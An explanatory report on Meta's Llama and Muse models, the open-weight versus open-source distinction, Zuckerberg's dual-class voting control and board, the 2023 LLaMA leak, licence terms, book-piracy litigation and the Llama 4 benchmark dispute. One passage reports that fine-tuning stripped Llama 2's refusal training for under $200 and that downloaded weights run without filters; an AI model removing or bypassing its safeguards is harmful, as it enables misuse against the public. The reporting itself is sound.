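# Meta's open and closed AI models under Mark Zuckerberg's voting control

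## What is an open-weight model, and how does Zuckerberg control Meta?

Meta Platforms is the American company that owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. Mark Zuckerberg founded it in 2004 and is still its chairman and chief executive. Its revenue in 2025 was about $201 billion, almost all of it from advertising. Since 2023 it has also been a major developer of large language models, AI systems that produce text by predicting it one piece at a time. Its first model family, Llama, became the best-known example of AI that outsiders could download and run themselves. Meta began a second family, Muse, in April 2026 with a model it kept private, and returned to downloadable models a few months later.

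This section explains what a company makes public when it releases a model, and how Zuckerberg, who owns less than a seventh of Meta's shares, can outvote all its other shareholders combined.

### Four kinds of access

A language model is a large file of numbers called weights. A computer converts text into numbers, combines them with the weights through many layers of multiplication and addition, and produces a probability for each possible next piece of text. Training gradually adjusts the weights until those predictions are good. After training, nearly everything the model can do is stored in that file. The software that runs it is short by comparison, and free versions are easy to find. A model with 70 billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Training a model of that size costs millions of dollars, while copying it costs almost nothing.

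With a closed model, the developer keeps the weights on its own servers. Users type into an app, or connect their own software through a paid interface, and receive only the answers. The developer can watch for misuse, block an account, fix a fault quickly or withdraw the model.

Some developers instead send the weights to people who apply for them, usually academic researchers who agree not to share the file. This works only if every recipient keeps that agreement, and the weights soon leaked when Meta tried it with the first Llama in 2023.

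An open-weight model is one whose weights the public can download. Most come with a licence, which often has conditions, such as a ban on certain uses or a rule that very large companies must ask permission first.

Open source is a stricter standard than open weight. The term comes from software, where the Open Source Initiative, a non-profit founded in 1998, maintains the standard definition. In October 2024 it published a definition for AI. Under that definition, a developer must let anyone use the system for any purpose without asking permission, and study, change and share it. The developer must also supply the weights, the code for training and running the model, and enough detail about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. The developer need not publish the data itself, a concession that some open-source advocates disliked.

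Llama falls short of this standard because its licence restricts use and Meta has not described the training data in enough detail. Outsiders can run and alter a Llama model, but they cannot check what went into it or rebuild it from scratch. Meta has still often called it open source, and others have adopted this looser usage. In a resolution for Meta's 2026 annual meeting, the National Legal and Policy Center, a shareholder group, described the company's main models as "somewhat open source". The phrase appears in Meta's *Definitive Proxy Statement* (2026), the document a listed company sends shareholders before they vote.

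### Why a release is permanent

Once a developer has put weights online and people have downloaded them, it cannot get them back. It can take down its own page and stop offering the licence to new users, but the copies on other people's machines keep working without an internet connection or any contact with the developer. The licence may still bind those who accepted it, but the developer first has to find out who is breaking it, and people who use a model to write fraudulent emails have no reason to identify themselves.

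This same fact explains much of the appeal of open weights. A hospital can run an open-weight model on its own computers, so patient records never leave the building. A business can build a product on one without worrying that the supplier will raise the price or retire the model, as suppliers of closed models do. Researchers can trace what happens inside the model as it runs, which they can't do through an interface that returns only text. Anyone with modest equipment can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on their own examples, and make it better at Icelandic or contract law for a tiny fraction of the original cost.

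Fine-tuning can also remove safeguards. Developers train their models to refuse certain requests, such as for help making a weapon, and the effect of that training is stored in the same weights as everything else the model has learned. In 2023 Pranav Gade and colleagues undid this training in a 13-billion-weight version of Llama 2 for less than $200, and the model kept its general abilities. Developers of closed models have further defences outside the weights, such as separate filters that check what users send and what the model returns. Someone who runs downloaded weights can leave these filters out.

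The difference is clearest when a problem is discovered late. Suppose researchers find, a year after a model's release, that it gives people real help attacking computer networks. The developer of a closed model can patch it or shut it off the same day. If the weights are public, the developer can issue a warning and release a safer version, but anyone who prefers the old one can keep it.

How much this matters depends on the model. A weak one adds little to what a criminal could already find with a search engine, and if another company has already published the weights of a similarly capable model, releasing one more changes less. Defenders of open release rely heavily on both points. Critics answer that nobody fully knows what a model can do when it is released, and that users keep finding ways to get more out of it afterwards. Both sides can be right about different models, so a company's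 release decision (whether and on what terms to let outsiders use a model) tends to get harder as its models improve.

A company can publish a closed model's weights later, but it cannot take back weights it has already published. Meta could therefore change its policy as often as it liked, but only for models whose weights it had not yet released. The Llama weights stayed in circulation after the company switched to closed models.

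### How 13.5% of the shares carry 60.8% of the votes

Meta has two classes of shares. Class A shares, which trade on the Nasdaq stock exchange, carry one vote each, while Class B shares carry ten. A share of either class represents an equal stake in the company's value. Founders of technology companies have often used this dual-class structure to sell most of a company while keeping control of it.

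In a company with 100 shares, a founder might hold 14 Class B shares, with ten votes each, and the public might hold 86 Class A shares, with one vote each. The founder would then have 140 of the 226 votes, or about 62%, while owning 14% of the shares.

If a fraction *b* of the shares has ten votes each and the rest have one, the ten-vote shares carry 10*b* / (1 + 9*b*) of the votes. This is more than half when *b* exceeds 1/11, or about 9.1%. A founder who holds all the ten-vote shares can then decide any simple-majority vote alone.

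Keeping a majority of the votes also limits how many shares the founder can sell. *Zuckerberg told Meta directors he might leave California* (Gerut, 2026) explains that Meta's Class B shares turn into Class A shares when Zuckerberg sells them. In the example, the founder could sell four of the 14 shares and still have 100 of 190 votes. After selling a fifth, the founder would have 90 of 181 votes, which is less than a majority.

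Meta's real numbers are close to the example. On 1 April 2026 it had 2,196,045,588 Class A shares and 342,377,716 Class B shares, and Zuckerberg controlled 99.8% of Class B. The table uses the holdings Meta reported in its proxy statement. The percentages of all shares and the last row are calculated from the share counts.

| Holder | Class A shares | Class B shares | Share of all stock | Share of votes |
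|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mark Zuckerberg | 0.6 million | 341.8 million | 13.5% | 60.8% |
| BlackRock (fund manager) | 157.8 million | none | 6.2% | 2.8% |
| FMR (fund manager, parent of Fidelity) | 134.6 million | none | 5.3% | 2.4% |
| Everyone else | 1,903.0 million | 0.6 million | 75.0% | 34.0% |

The two fund managers' rows are approximate because their holdings come from older filings, dated February 2024 and April 2025. Zuckerberg's row is more reliable. His shares sit in a trust and a set of holding companies, and he alone decides how to vote all of them. The small Class A holding belongs to a research charity, the Chan Zuckerberg Biohub. He votes those shares but has no financial interest in them. Meta's other directors and executive officers together have about 0.02% of the votes.

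By October 2026 the figures had barely changed. Gerut put Zuckerberg at about 60.6% of the votes and 13.4% of the company. His share of the votes has risen from 53.7% in 2013, even though Meta regularly issues new Class A shares to employees, because the company also buys back and retires Class A shares, which removes votes that other people could have cast. It spent $26.3 billion on these buybacks in 2025 alone.

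### Who chooses the directors

Shareholders elect Meta's whole board every year. The board had twelve seats in 2026, and Zuckerberg can fill all of them without anyone else's support because he has most of the votes. The board may nominate only candidates recommended by a committee of four directors, which does not include Zuckerberg. This gives other people a say in who reaches the ballot, but the committee's members also need Zuckerberg's votes to keep their board seats.

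Meta is what Nasdaq calls a controlled company, one in which a single person or group holds more than half of the votes for directors. Nasdaq normally requires most of a listed company's directors to be independent, which roughly means that they aren't managers and have no ties to the company that would interfere with their judgment. It also requires independent directors to set executives' pay and oversee director nominations. A controlled company is exempt from these requirements but must still have an independent audit committee.

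Meta qualifies for these exemptions but says it uses none of them. Of the twelve directors on its 2026 slate, all but Zuckerberg counted as independent, and only independent directors sit on the standing committees. Meta's *Corporate Governance Guidelines* commit the board to an independent majority even though Meta is a controlled company, but this is the board's own policy, and no exchange rule requires Meta to keep it. A privacy settlement with the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, does impose its own independence requirements on the directors who oversee privacy and those who choose nominees.

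The exchange's test of independence is also narrower than the everyday meaning of the word. It concerns a director's ties to the company, and the board itself judges whether a tie matters. In 2026, Meta's board considered several such ties. Meta had bought WaveForms AI, a start-up in which director Marc Andreessen's venture capital firm held a stake, and it paid for services from companies that two other directors run. The board concluded that none of this impaired their judgment. Tony Xu, the head of the delivery company DoorDash, also counts as independent, and according to Gerut he told his colleagues on a special board committee that he was a personal friend of Zuckerberg. Zuckerberg's voting control lets him decide who sits on the board, whatever independent directors can legally do once they are there.

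If Class B shares ever fall below half of the total votes, Meta's charter will automatically divide the board into three groups with staggered three-year terms. Shareholders could then replace only about a third of the directors each year, so a new outside majority would need two annual meetings to take control of the board.

### A third class of shares

In October 2026 Meta moved to create Class C shares, which have no votes, and to give every shareholder one for each Class A or Class B share they own. This would further loosen the link between owning the company and controlling it. Meta's *Schedule 14C Information Statement* (2026), a notice to shareholders about a decision already taken, lists raising capital, paying employees and buying other companies among the uses for the new shares. Meta could do all of these with Class C shares without diluting anyone's votes.

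The need to fund AI is the main pressure behind the plan. Rijo (2026), in *Meta's forecasts show it must raise hundreds of billions*, reported that management gave the board forecasts in May showing that Meta would need hundreds of billions of dollars over several years. Zuckerberg told a special committee of directors that he would not support a large sale of shares that reduced his voting power. His majority was in no immediate danger. Based on April share counts, Meta would have to issue about 1.2 billion new Class A shares, more than half as many as already exist, before he fell below 50%. Gerut valued those new shares at about $700 billion.

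Zuckerberg had enough votes to give the plan shareholder approval on his own. The special committee negotiated for eight months and recommended the plan unanimously, and the board approved it on 19 October. The next day, seven of Zuckerberg's holding companies, which together held 56.1% of the votes, signed a written consent. Delaware law and Meta's charter required no other shareholder approval, so Meta held no meeting or wider vote. The other shareholders learned of the decision from the notice.

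Zuckerberg may freely sell 20% of his Class C shares under an agreement described in Meta's *Form 8-K* (2026). The other 80% are "stapled", meaning that for each one he sells, he must generally also sell a voting share or convert a Class B share into Class A. For every quarter that he works full-time as an executive or executive chair, another 2.5% of his original Class C shares is released from this restriction, so all 80% could be free after eight years.

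After the distribution, the 100-share company has 200 shares. The founder has 28 of them, 14 with ten votes each and 14 with none. If he sells the fifth of his non-voting shares that he is free to sell, he owns 12.6% of the company. If he eventually sells all 14, he owns 7%. Either way, he keeps 62% of the votes. Under the present rules, he would lose his majority before his stake fell to 7%.

Class C does not exist yet. The new charter is due to take effect on 19 January 2027, but that date is in some doubt because shareholders have sued in the Delaware Court of Chancery, which specialises in company disputes. According to Law360's *Meta Share Plan Fight Gets January Injunction Hearing*, the court will consider in early January whether to halt the plan temporarily. Scott (2026), in *April Delaware Trial Will Decide Whether Meta (NASDAQ: META) Can Shield Zuckerberg's Voting Power*, reported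 that the trial would be in April. Zuckerberg keeps his present voting majority whichever side wins.

### An ordinary Delaware corporation

Meta remains a Delaware corporation. At the end of January 2025, Babu's *Meta in talks to reincorporate in Texas or another state, exit Delaware* relayed a Wall Street Journal report that the company was discussing a move. Its October 2026 filings still list Delaware as its state of incorporation, and it arranged to file the new charter there.

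Meta is also an ordinary for-profit company. Delaware also allows public benefit corporations, whose charters must name some benefit to society and whose directors must weigh that benefit against the shareholders' financial interests. Anthropic has this form, and OpenAI's main business adopted it in October 2025. Meta's charter contains no such purpose. Its mission statement, "to build the future of human connection and the technology that makes it possible", describes the company's aims, and Meta can rewrite it at any time. Meta's legal form neither requires nor forbids publishing a model's weights, so openness there has always been a matter of company policy.

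Meta's policy on releasing model weights changed repeatedly between February 2023 and October 2026. The company went from sharing weights with approved researchers to offering them to almost anyone, then to a closed model, then back to open weights. Zuckerberg's share of the votes hardly changed, from about 61% in 2024 to 60.6% in October 2026, so his control cannot by itself explain the timing or direction of the policy changes. It might explain why each change was so easy to make, if nobody else at Meta could refuse. It is also possible that competition and the cost of AI would have led any management to make much the same changes, with or without a controlling founder.

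## How did Llama go from a researchers-only release to a free download?

In February 2023 Meta offered its first Llama model only to researchers who applied for it, and barred commercial use. By July 2024 anyone could download a Llama model that performed about as well as the best closed ones, and nearly every company could build products on it without paying Meta. In between, the first model leaked, two senators complained to Zuckerberg, and Meta's executives argued for months over what to do with the next one.

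### LLaMA, February 2023

Meta had recently had a bad experience with open release. In November 2022 its research laboratory, FAIR (Fundamental AI Research), put Galactica, a language model trained on scientific texts, online. Goldman (2024) recounts in *How Mark Zuckerberg has fully rebuilt Meta around Llama* that Galactica cited research papers that did not exist and wrote about the benefits of eating crushed glass. Scientists were appalled, and Meta shut it down after three days. Twelve days later OpenAI released ChatGPT, and Meta suddenly looked far behind.

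The New York Times (2023) reported that Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist and a Turing Award winner, told Zuckerberg in early 2023 that Meta should match OpenAI's technology. LeCun had long argued that if Meta published its models, outside developers would improve them and help the company catch up. His colleagues in Paris had almost finished a language model called Genesis and wanted to publish it.

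Meta's legal and policy staff resisted an open release. They reminded Zuckerberg of the years of criticism that followed the 2016 American election, and argued that the company would be blamed if someone misused a published model. Jennifer Newstead, the chief legal officer, warned him that releasing it openly could draw scrutiny from regulators who were already pursuing Meta. At a meeting in late January, Zuckerberg announced that he would reorganise parts of the company around AI. He wanted to release something quickly, and Genesis was the model available. Meta renamed it LLaMA, for "Large Language Model Meta AI".

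This account comes from anonymous sources. Five people told the Times about the staff's resistance, and two described Newstead's warning. The Times attributes the January reorganisation to Zuckerberg but does not say who chose to limit LLaMA to researchers.

Meta published those terms on 24 February in *Introducing LLaMA* (2023). The licence allowed only non-commercial research. Academics, government bodies, civil society groups and industry laboratories could apply for the weights, and Meta would judge each application separately. On the social network X, LeCun attributed the caution to the abuse Meta had received over Galactica. His explanation fits the Times's story about the lawyers. The terms look like a compromise that let the researchers share their model and gave the legal staff some control over who received it.

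The model was unusually well suited to sharing. *LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023) described four versions, with about 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion weights. Developers at the time often chose a model's size to get the best result from a fixed training budget. Touvron and colleagues also considered the cost of running the model afterwards, which recurs with every answer. They therefore trained fairly small models for much longer than usual, on 1 to 1.4 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Their 13-billion-weight version beat GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion weights, on most of the tests they tried, and it ran on a single graphics chip. Training the largest version took about 21 days on 2,048 such chips. A university laboratory could not have afforded that training, but it could easily run the smaller versions.

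Touvron and colleagues also used only data that was publicly available and, in their words, "compatible with open sourcing". They published a full breakdown of the data. 67% of the text came from Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages, and the rest from sources such as Wikipedia, scientific papers and the code-sharing site GitHub. The 4.5% that came from books included Books3, a publicly available collection that contained copyrighted works and later featured in a lawsuit against Meta.

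### The leak and the senators' letter

About a week after the announcement, someone posted a torrent link to the weights on 4chan, an anonymous message board. Torrents are a way to share large files, and each person who downloads a file can also pass pieces of it to others. Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* called the posting the first public leak of a major technology company's proprietary AI model. Meta had sent LLaMA to 4,000 outside researchers, according to the Times, and any of them could have copied the files.

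Meta did not deny the leak. A spokesperson told Vice that some people had tried to get around the approval process, but that the release strategy still balanced "responsibility and openness". The company also sent copyright takedown requests to websites that hosted the weights, including GitHub. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, later told Goldman that the attempt to contain the model had been "a bit like Swiss cheese".

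Researchers at Stanford University soon built a chatbot called Alpaca from LLaMA and put it online. According to a New York Times report that the NZ Herald republished in May 2023, a Stanford researcher got Alpaca to explain how to dispose of a dead body without being caught. In a private chat, he compared public distribution of the technology to leaving a grenade in a grocery store. Stanford took the chatbot down. LeCun was less worried, telling the Times that small groups could already write disinformation and hate speech without AI, and that social networks could stop it from spreading.

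On 6 June, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley (2023) wrote to Zuckerberg. Blumenthal, a Democrat, chaired the Senate's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law, and Hawley was its senior Republican. They accepted that open models could help researchers find flaws and could prevent a few companies from dominating AI, but complained that Meta had released LLaMA carelessly. LLaMA wrote a note in which someone pretends to be a person's son and asks for money, a request that ChatGPT refused. The senators argued that Meta should have expected the weights to spread, and that it had barely considered the consequences in its published documents.

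Most of the senators' questions were about safety tests and safeguards, but they also asked how Meta had decided to release the model to researchers, whom it had consulted inside and outside the company, and whether it had a policy on when a model would be too capable to publish. They wanted answers by 15 June. Unlike a subpoena, the letter had no legal force. Six weeks after the senators wrote, Meta released a better model with far fewer restrictions.

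### Did the leak cause the later openness?

Several people at Meta already wanted to publish its models before LLaMA leaked and the company could no longer keep it private. LeCun told Goldman that his first question when Zuckerberg recruited him in 2013 was whether the company would share its research, and that Zuckerberg assured him it would. The Paris team wanted to publish LLaMA when it was still called Genesis, and had chosen its training data with open release in mind. SiliconANGLE's *Meta releases LLaMA to democratize access to large language AI models* (2023) quoted Zuckerberg's launch-day post, which said Meta was "committed to this open model of research". He was talking about sharing with researchers, though, which is much narrower than letting any business use a model.

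After the leak, Meta could still choose how to release its next model. The leaked files remained under a non-commercial licence, so companies could not legally build products on them. Llama 2 was a new model whose weights had not leaked, and Meta could have kept it on its own servers, as OpenAI did with GPT-4.

The leak did provide evidence of demand. LeCun told Goldman that he and other leaders were surprised by how many people wanted the leaked model. Developers and researchers wrote directly to him, to Zuckerberg and to Andrew Bosworth, the chief technology officer, urging them to publish the next one openly. Their messages led to weekly calls in which the leaders debated what to do. LeCun's account is good evidence that the leak influenced the discussion, although he had wanted open release all along. Demand was also visible in the requests Meta received for access to LLaMA, which numbered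 more than 100,000, according to the Times.

The leak also hurt the supporters of openness, because it drew the senators' attention and seemed to confirm the legal staff's fears. It probably made Meta decide sooner, and gave LeCun's side a stronger commercial argument, but it is less likely that Meta would have kept its later models closed without the 4chan leak.

### Llama 2 and the 700-million-user clause

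Meta released Llama 2 on 18 July 2023 in versions with 7, 13 and 70 billion weights, all trained on 2 trillion tokens. This time it also published versions tuned for conversation, which its researchers had trained to refuse dangerous requests. That partly answered the senators' complaint about the fake note from a son, although anyone with the weights could undo the training. The researchers said in their technical paper that they were holding back a version with 34 billion weights because they had not had time to test it thoroughly for harmful behaviour.

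The bigger change was in Llama 2's licence, which let businesses use the models, alter them and sell products built on them without paying Meta. It had three notable conditions. Users had to follow a policy that banned purposes such as fraud and weapons development. They could not use Llama 2's output to improve other companies' language models. And any company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users when Llama 2 came out had to ask Meta for a separate licence, which Meta could refuse.

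Only a handful of companies were that large. Fortune (2023) pointed out that Snapchat, a social media competitor, had reached 750 million monthly users. The clause counted users at the time of release, so it would not apply to a start-up that later grew past 700 million. Goldman describes the clause as meant mainly to deter Meta's biggest rivals. It could also bring in some money. Bloomberg (2023) reported that Zuckerberg told investors that year he did not expect large firms such as Google to pay much for Meta's models in the near term, but hoped they might eventually.

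Meta made Llama 2's weights easier to get than the first model's, and outsiders could do far more with them, but it disclosed less about the training data. Touvron and colleagues had listed each source in LLaMA's training data and its share of the total. For Llama 2, Meta gave only a general description. It had at least two reasons to say less. Goldman notes that observers regarded the training data as Meta's main competitive advantage, and authors had begun to sue the company over copyright.

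### Llama 3 and Llama 3.1

Meta released the first Llama 3 models in April 2024, along with a new version of Meta AI, its chatbot for Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp and the web. Three months later, it released Llama 3.1, whose largest version had 405 billion weights. Meta trained that version on up to 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips, using almost fifty times as much computation as it had for the largest Llama 2 model.

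| Release | Date | Weights (billions) | Training text (trillions of tokens) | Main terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | February 2023 | 7, 13, 33, 65 | 1.0 to 1.4 | Approved applicants only; no commercial use |
| Llama 2 | July 2023 | 7, 13, 70 | 2 | Commercial use allowed; largest companies must ask |
| Llama 3 | April 2024 | 8, 70 | about 15 | Same, but products must display the Llama name |
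| Llama 3.1 | July 2024 | 8, 70, 405 | about 15 | Same, but developers may train other models on its output |

With Llama 3.1, Meta began allowing developers to train other models on Llama's answers, as long as the new model's name started with "Llama". This mattered to smaller developers because a common way to make a good small model is to train it on thousands of example answers written by a large one. Developers of closed models usually forbid this if the result would compete with their own products.

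The largest Llama model was free to download but expensive to run. At two bytes each, its 405 billion weights take up 810 gigabytes, more than the combined memory of the chips in a server with eight H100s. Meta supplied a compressed version that fitted on one such server, but the server cost several hundred thousand dollars. Most people who used the model therefore rented it from a cloud company, though they had a choice of suppliers.

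The release decision had also become more consequential. The first LLaMA was competitive with the best models its creators tested, but the field had already advanced with ChatGPT. The largest Llama 3.1 model matched or beat the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic on several tests, according to Goldman. By November 2024 people had downloaded Llama models more than 600 million times. Dustin Moskovitz, who co-founded Facebook with Zuckerberg and later became a major funder of AI safety work, told Goldman that he did not object to open models in general but thought it inappropriate "to keep releasing ever more powerful versions".

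### Why the Open Source Initiative objected

Zuckerberg called Llama 2 open source when he announced it, and the Open Source Initiative disagreed almost at once. *Meta's LLaMa license is not Open Source* applied the organisation's long-standing definition of open-source software, not the definition of open-source AI that it published later, in 2024. Under the software definition, a licence may not discriminate against any person, group or field of work. The 700-million-user clause treats some companies differently from everyone else, and the list of banned purposes excludes some kinds of use. The organisation accused Meta of confusing open source with "resources available to some users under some conditions".

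Meta kept the term and most of the conditions. In *Meta's LLaMa license is still not Open Source*, the Initiative made the same complaint about the Llama 3 models and cited a similar judgment by the Free Software Foundation, an older group that campaigns for users' freedom to study and change software. Llama 3.2, released in September 2024, had already provided an even clearer case of discrimination, because its licence withheld the new image-interpreting models from people and companies based in the European Union.

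Clegg dismissed the dispute, telling Goldman that it reminded him of people who insist that vinyl is the only proper way to listen to music. He also said that only a few weak models would meet the Initiative's definition and that nobody owns the words "open source". He was right about the words, but his point about weak models is a better answer to the 2024 definition, which includes requirements about training data, than to the original complaint about the licence. Meta could have removed the 700-million-user clause without making Llama any less capable. Mistral, a French start-up, had been publishing strong models under a standard open-source licence since September 2023.

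For most developers the difference was small, because they had fewer than 700 million users and didn't plan to use the models in prohibited ways. The label still helped Meta attract programmers who cared about open source, and it could matter in law. The European Union's AI Act, which came into force in August 2024, exempts developers of free and open-source models from some of its documentation rules, unless the models are among the most powerful.

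### Zuckerberg's case for giving Llama away

Zuckerberg published a letter, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, with Llama 3.1 on 23 July 2024. He compared AI to operating systems. Companies once sold their own closed versions of Unix, but Linux, which anyone could use and change, eventually became the standard for servers. He expected open AI models to become the standard in the same way, as developers adapted them to their needs and ran them more cheaply.

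Zuckerberg's central argument was that Meta did not make its money by selling access to models, so releasing Llama "doesn't undercut our revenue, sustainability, or ability to invest in research", whereas it would for a company such as OpenAI. If OpenAI published its best model, customers could run it themselves or buy it from a cheaper supplier, and OpenAI would lose much of its income. Meta sells advertising, and a competitor that ran Llama on its own servers would not take advertisers from Facebook. Outside developers might also find ways to make Llama cheaper or better, which Meta could then use in its own apps.

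Zuckerberg also said that he did not want Meta to depend on another company's AI as it depends on Apple and Google, which control the software on the phones that most of its users use to reach it. He had long resented the rules and fees that the two companies impose. If many developers used Llama, chip makers and cloud companies would design products to work well with it, and no rival could easily shut Meta out. Patrick Wendell, a co-founder of the data company Databricks, described the strategy to Goldman as giving away the core technology so that nobody else could monopolise it.

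Zuckerberg also argued that one release would not give away much of Meta's lead, because competitors were advancing so quickly that Meta would have to keep improving anyway. On safety, he wrote that more people could inspect an open model for faults, and that large institutions with more computing power could use open models to defend against smaller attackers. He also argued that keeping models closed would not keep them from China, because spies could steal the weights. These arguments are open to dispute, especially the one about attackers, who may need to succeed only once while defenders have to protect everything.

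The commercial argument persuaded some people outside Meta more than others. Shweta Khajuria, an analyst at Wolfe Research, told Goldman that open release was "a stroke of genius" that had helped Meta to catch up. Abhishek Nagaraj, a business professor at Berkeley, called it "the big puzzle" and found it hard to justify on economic grounds alone. Meta expected to spend as much as $40 billion on capital projects in 2024. Because Meta did not sell access to its models, releasing them would do little damage to its income, but that does not explain how the spending would pay off.

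Court records from a copyright case show that Meta forecast $2 billion to $3 billion in revenue from generative AI in 2025, and between $460 billion and $1.4 trillion over the following ten years. The forecast covers generative AI as a whole, so it is consistent with Zuckerberg's claim that Meta was not in the business of selling models. But it shows how much money might eventually depend on how Meta offered its AI to others.

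### Reservations about future models

According to The Decoder, Zuckerberg said in mid-2023, before Llama 2, that Meta would have to reconsider publishing its models if AI reached superintelligence, a level far beyond human ability. He thought existing models were still too limited to justify the same caution.

Zuckerberg was more specific in April 2024, in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel released the same day as Llama 3. He said he favoured open release but had not committed to publishing everything Meta made, and that the company would hold back a model if it gained a new kind of ability that made publishing it irresponsible. He did not say what that ability would be or who would judge it.

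He also told Patel that Meta tends to publish the tools and infrastructure beneath its products, but does not publish the code for Instagram. If an AI model became the product itself, he said, publishing it would be a harder economic choice, because Meta would be giving away what it wanted to sell. He did not think this had happened yet.

The July letter sounded more definite, but its main argument depended on the same condition. Zuckerberg could change course without contradicting the letter if Meta began to earn money directly from its models, or if he decided that a model was too dangerous. The public could easily have missed this because other Meta executives made much stronger statements. Fortune (2024) reported that Manohar Paluri, a vice president working on generative AI, told a conference in December 2024 that AI would progress over the coming decades only "if we go the open route".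 Meta moved away from that position in 2025.

### Who made the decisions?

The best evidence concerns Llama 2. LeCun and Joelle Pineau, who led FAIR, wanted a wide open release. Goldman reports that other executives mainly objected that customers who got used to a free model might never agree to pay for one, and that Meta could face legal trouble if somebody used the model for hacking. Ahmad Al-Dahle, the head of generative AI, recalled that Zuckerberg spoke to "everybody who was either for, anti, or in the middle". LeCun said that Zuckerberg then made the final decision himself, saying, "Okay, we're just going to do it."

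LeCun and Al-Dahle both spoke under their own names and knew the discussions first-hand, which makes their account stronger than most reporting on a company's internal debates. But both worked for Zuckerberg and had reason to be generous in crediting him with a decision that looked like a success by November 2024. LeCun had also won the argument, and the executives who lost it are neither named nor quoted. LeCun's own position is clear because he defended it publicly at the time. "The platform that will win will be the open one," he told the Times in May 2023, two months before the release.

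The Times's earlier account of LLaMA also has researchers in favour, lawyers and policy staff against, and Zuckerberg choosing between them. The Times relied on different people and was more critical of Meta, so its agreement with Goldman gives Goldman's account some support. There is much less evidence for Llama 3 and 3.1. Zuckerberg signed the July 2024 letter and presented the policy as his own, but no comparable account has emerged of a debate inside Meta before those releases. Llama 2's success may have left little to debate.

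Clegg told Goldman that having a founder in charge gave Meta "a very short line of command". Erik Meijer, a former engineering leader at Meta, compared the company's turn to AI to "pivoting a giant supertanker" and doubted that anyone but a leader like Zuckerberg could have done it. Meta had laid Meijer off in November 2022, before the first LLaMA came out, so he did not see those decisions firsthand.

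Internal documents offer another kind of evidence, but about a different decision, Meta's use of books to train Llama without permission. Thirteen authors sued the company over the use of their books in *Kadrey v. Meta*. The *Order Denying the Plaintiffs' Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2025), by Judge Vince Chhabria of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, sets out the history. In October 2022 Meta downloaded Library Genesis, or LibGen, a website that offers free copies of books regardless of copyright, to find out whether such books would improve its models. It planned to buy licences if they did, and its head of generative AI discussed spending up to $100 million.

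In the negotiations, publishers often did not hold the necessary rights, some did not reply, and only one proposed a price. In spring 2023, "following escalation to CEO Mark Zuckerberg", Meta decided to train on the LibGen copies instead, and it later gave up on the licences.

The judge included this in a section of facts that the two sides did not dispute, except where he noted otherwise, so it is the most reliable evidence that an important decision about Llama went up to Zuckerberg. However, escalation means only that employees took the matter to him, and the order does not record what he said. In a letter to the judge in *Kadrey, et al v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, the authors' lawyers quoted an internal Meta memo in which LibGen, "a dataset we know to be pirated", was approved for Llama 3 after an escalation to Zuckerberg (Pritt, 2025). The lawyers chose which words to quote, though, and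 much of the surrounding material is blacked out.

Other claims about Zuckerberg's role are weaker because they come only from people suing him or Meta. Bloomberg Law's *Zuckerberg Approved AI Training on Pirated Books, Filings Say* (2025) reported that the authors alleged he approved the use of LibGen. In May 2026 five publishers and the novelist Scott Turow sued Meta and Zuckerberg, accusing him of personally authorising the infringement, according to AP's *Mark Zuckerberg 'personally authorized' Meta's copyright infringement, publishers allege* (2026). No court has ruled on that accusation. Chhabria ruled for Meta on the thirteen authors' main claim because they had not shown that its training harmed the market for their books, but he stressed that the ruling did not make such training lawful in general.

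Zuckerberg may yet give more direct testimony. A federal judge in California ruled that he must sit for a deposition, or pretrial questioning under oath, in four AI copyright cases. The judge accepted that he has first-hand knowledge of Meta's decisions on AI development, according to Law360's *Zuckerberg Must Sit For Deposition In AI Copyright Suits*. The lawyers will mainly ask about training data. The Kadrey evidence does not show who decided to publish any model's weights, but if employees took a question about training data to Zuckerberg, it is hard to believe that they decided to release the whole model without him.

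These accounts don't show Meta's board taking part in the decisions. Goldman names the executives who debated Llama 2, and the Times describes the arguments among executives before LLaMA, but neither mentions a director other than Zuckerberg. Chhabria's history of the LibGen decision traces it no higher than the chief executive. Directors may well have heard about the releases, since boards meet in private and management usually briefs them on major products. No public evidence shows that they voted on a release or that Zuckerberg asked for their approval.

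That would not be unusual, because companies normally leave a product's licence terms to management. A chief executive with no special shares could have released Llama 2 in the same way, but would have had to consider whether the directors and shareholders might replace them if the release went badly. Zuckerberg did not have to consider this because he held about 61% of the votes.

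## Why did Meta turn to closed models in 2025, and back to open weights in 2026?

Meta published the weights of new Llama models in April 2025, as it had in 2023 and 2024. Its next major language model, Muse Spark, came out a year later, and Meta did not publish the weights. By October 2026 the company was publishing weights again, but not those of its best model. Over this period, Zuckerberg's stated reasons were safety, the danger of concentrated power, and American leadership in AI. Meta also replaced the people in charge of its models and began to charge developers for access.

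### Llama 4 and the benchmark dispute

Meta released Llama 4 Scout and Llama 4 Maverick on 5 April 2025, under much the same licence as before. Both were mixture-of-experts models, which divide many of their weights into groups and use only a few groups for each token, so they need less computation than their size suggests. Scout had 109 billion weights and Maverick 400 billion, but each used only 17 billion per token. Both could interpret images, so the licence excluded people and companies based in the European Union, as Llama 3.2's had for its image models.

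By then Llama faced stronger open-weight competition. In January the Chinese company DeepSeek had released, under a licence with almost no conditions, R1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. R1 came close to OpenAI's best reasoning model on several mathematics and coding tests. Meta had no reasoning model to release with Llama 4, and many developers found the new models disappointing at writing code. A year later, in *Meta Debuts ‘Muse Spark’ AI, Challenging Rival Models From OpenAI, Google*, Abdullahi (2026) recalled "yawns from developers".

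The dispute over benchmarks did more damage to Meta's reputation. At launch Meta advertised that Maverick ranked second on LMArena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. But Meta had submitted an experimental version tuned for conversation, not the version it released for download. When LMArena tested the downloadable model a few days later, it came 32nd. LMArena changed its rules and said Meta should have made the difference clearer.

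Some critics also accused Meta of training Llama 4 on the questions in standard tests. Al-Dahle, then head of generative AI, replied that this was "simply not true and we would never do that" (Fortune, 2026). No public evidence has contradicted that denial. But LeCun told the Financial Times in January 2026 that the "results were fudged a little bit", saying the team had used different versions of the model for different tests. He was about to start his own company and was critical of Meta's new direction, but his description fits what happened on LMArena.

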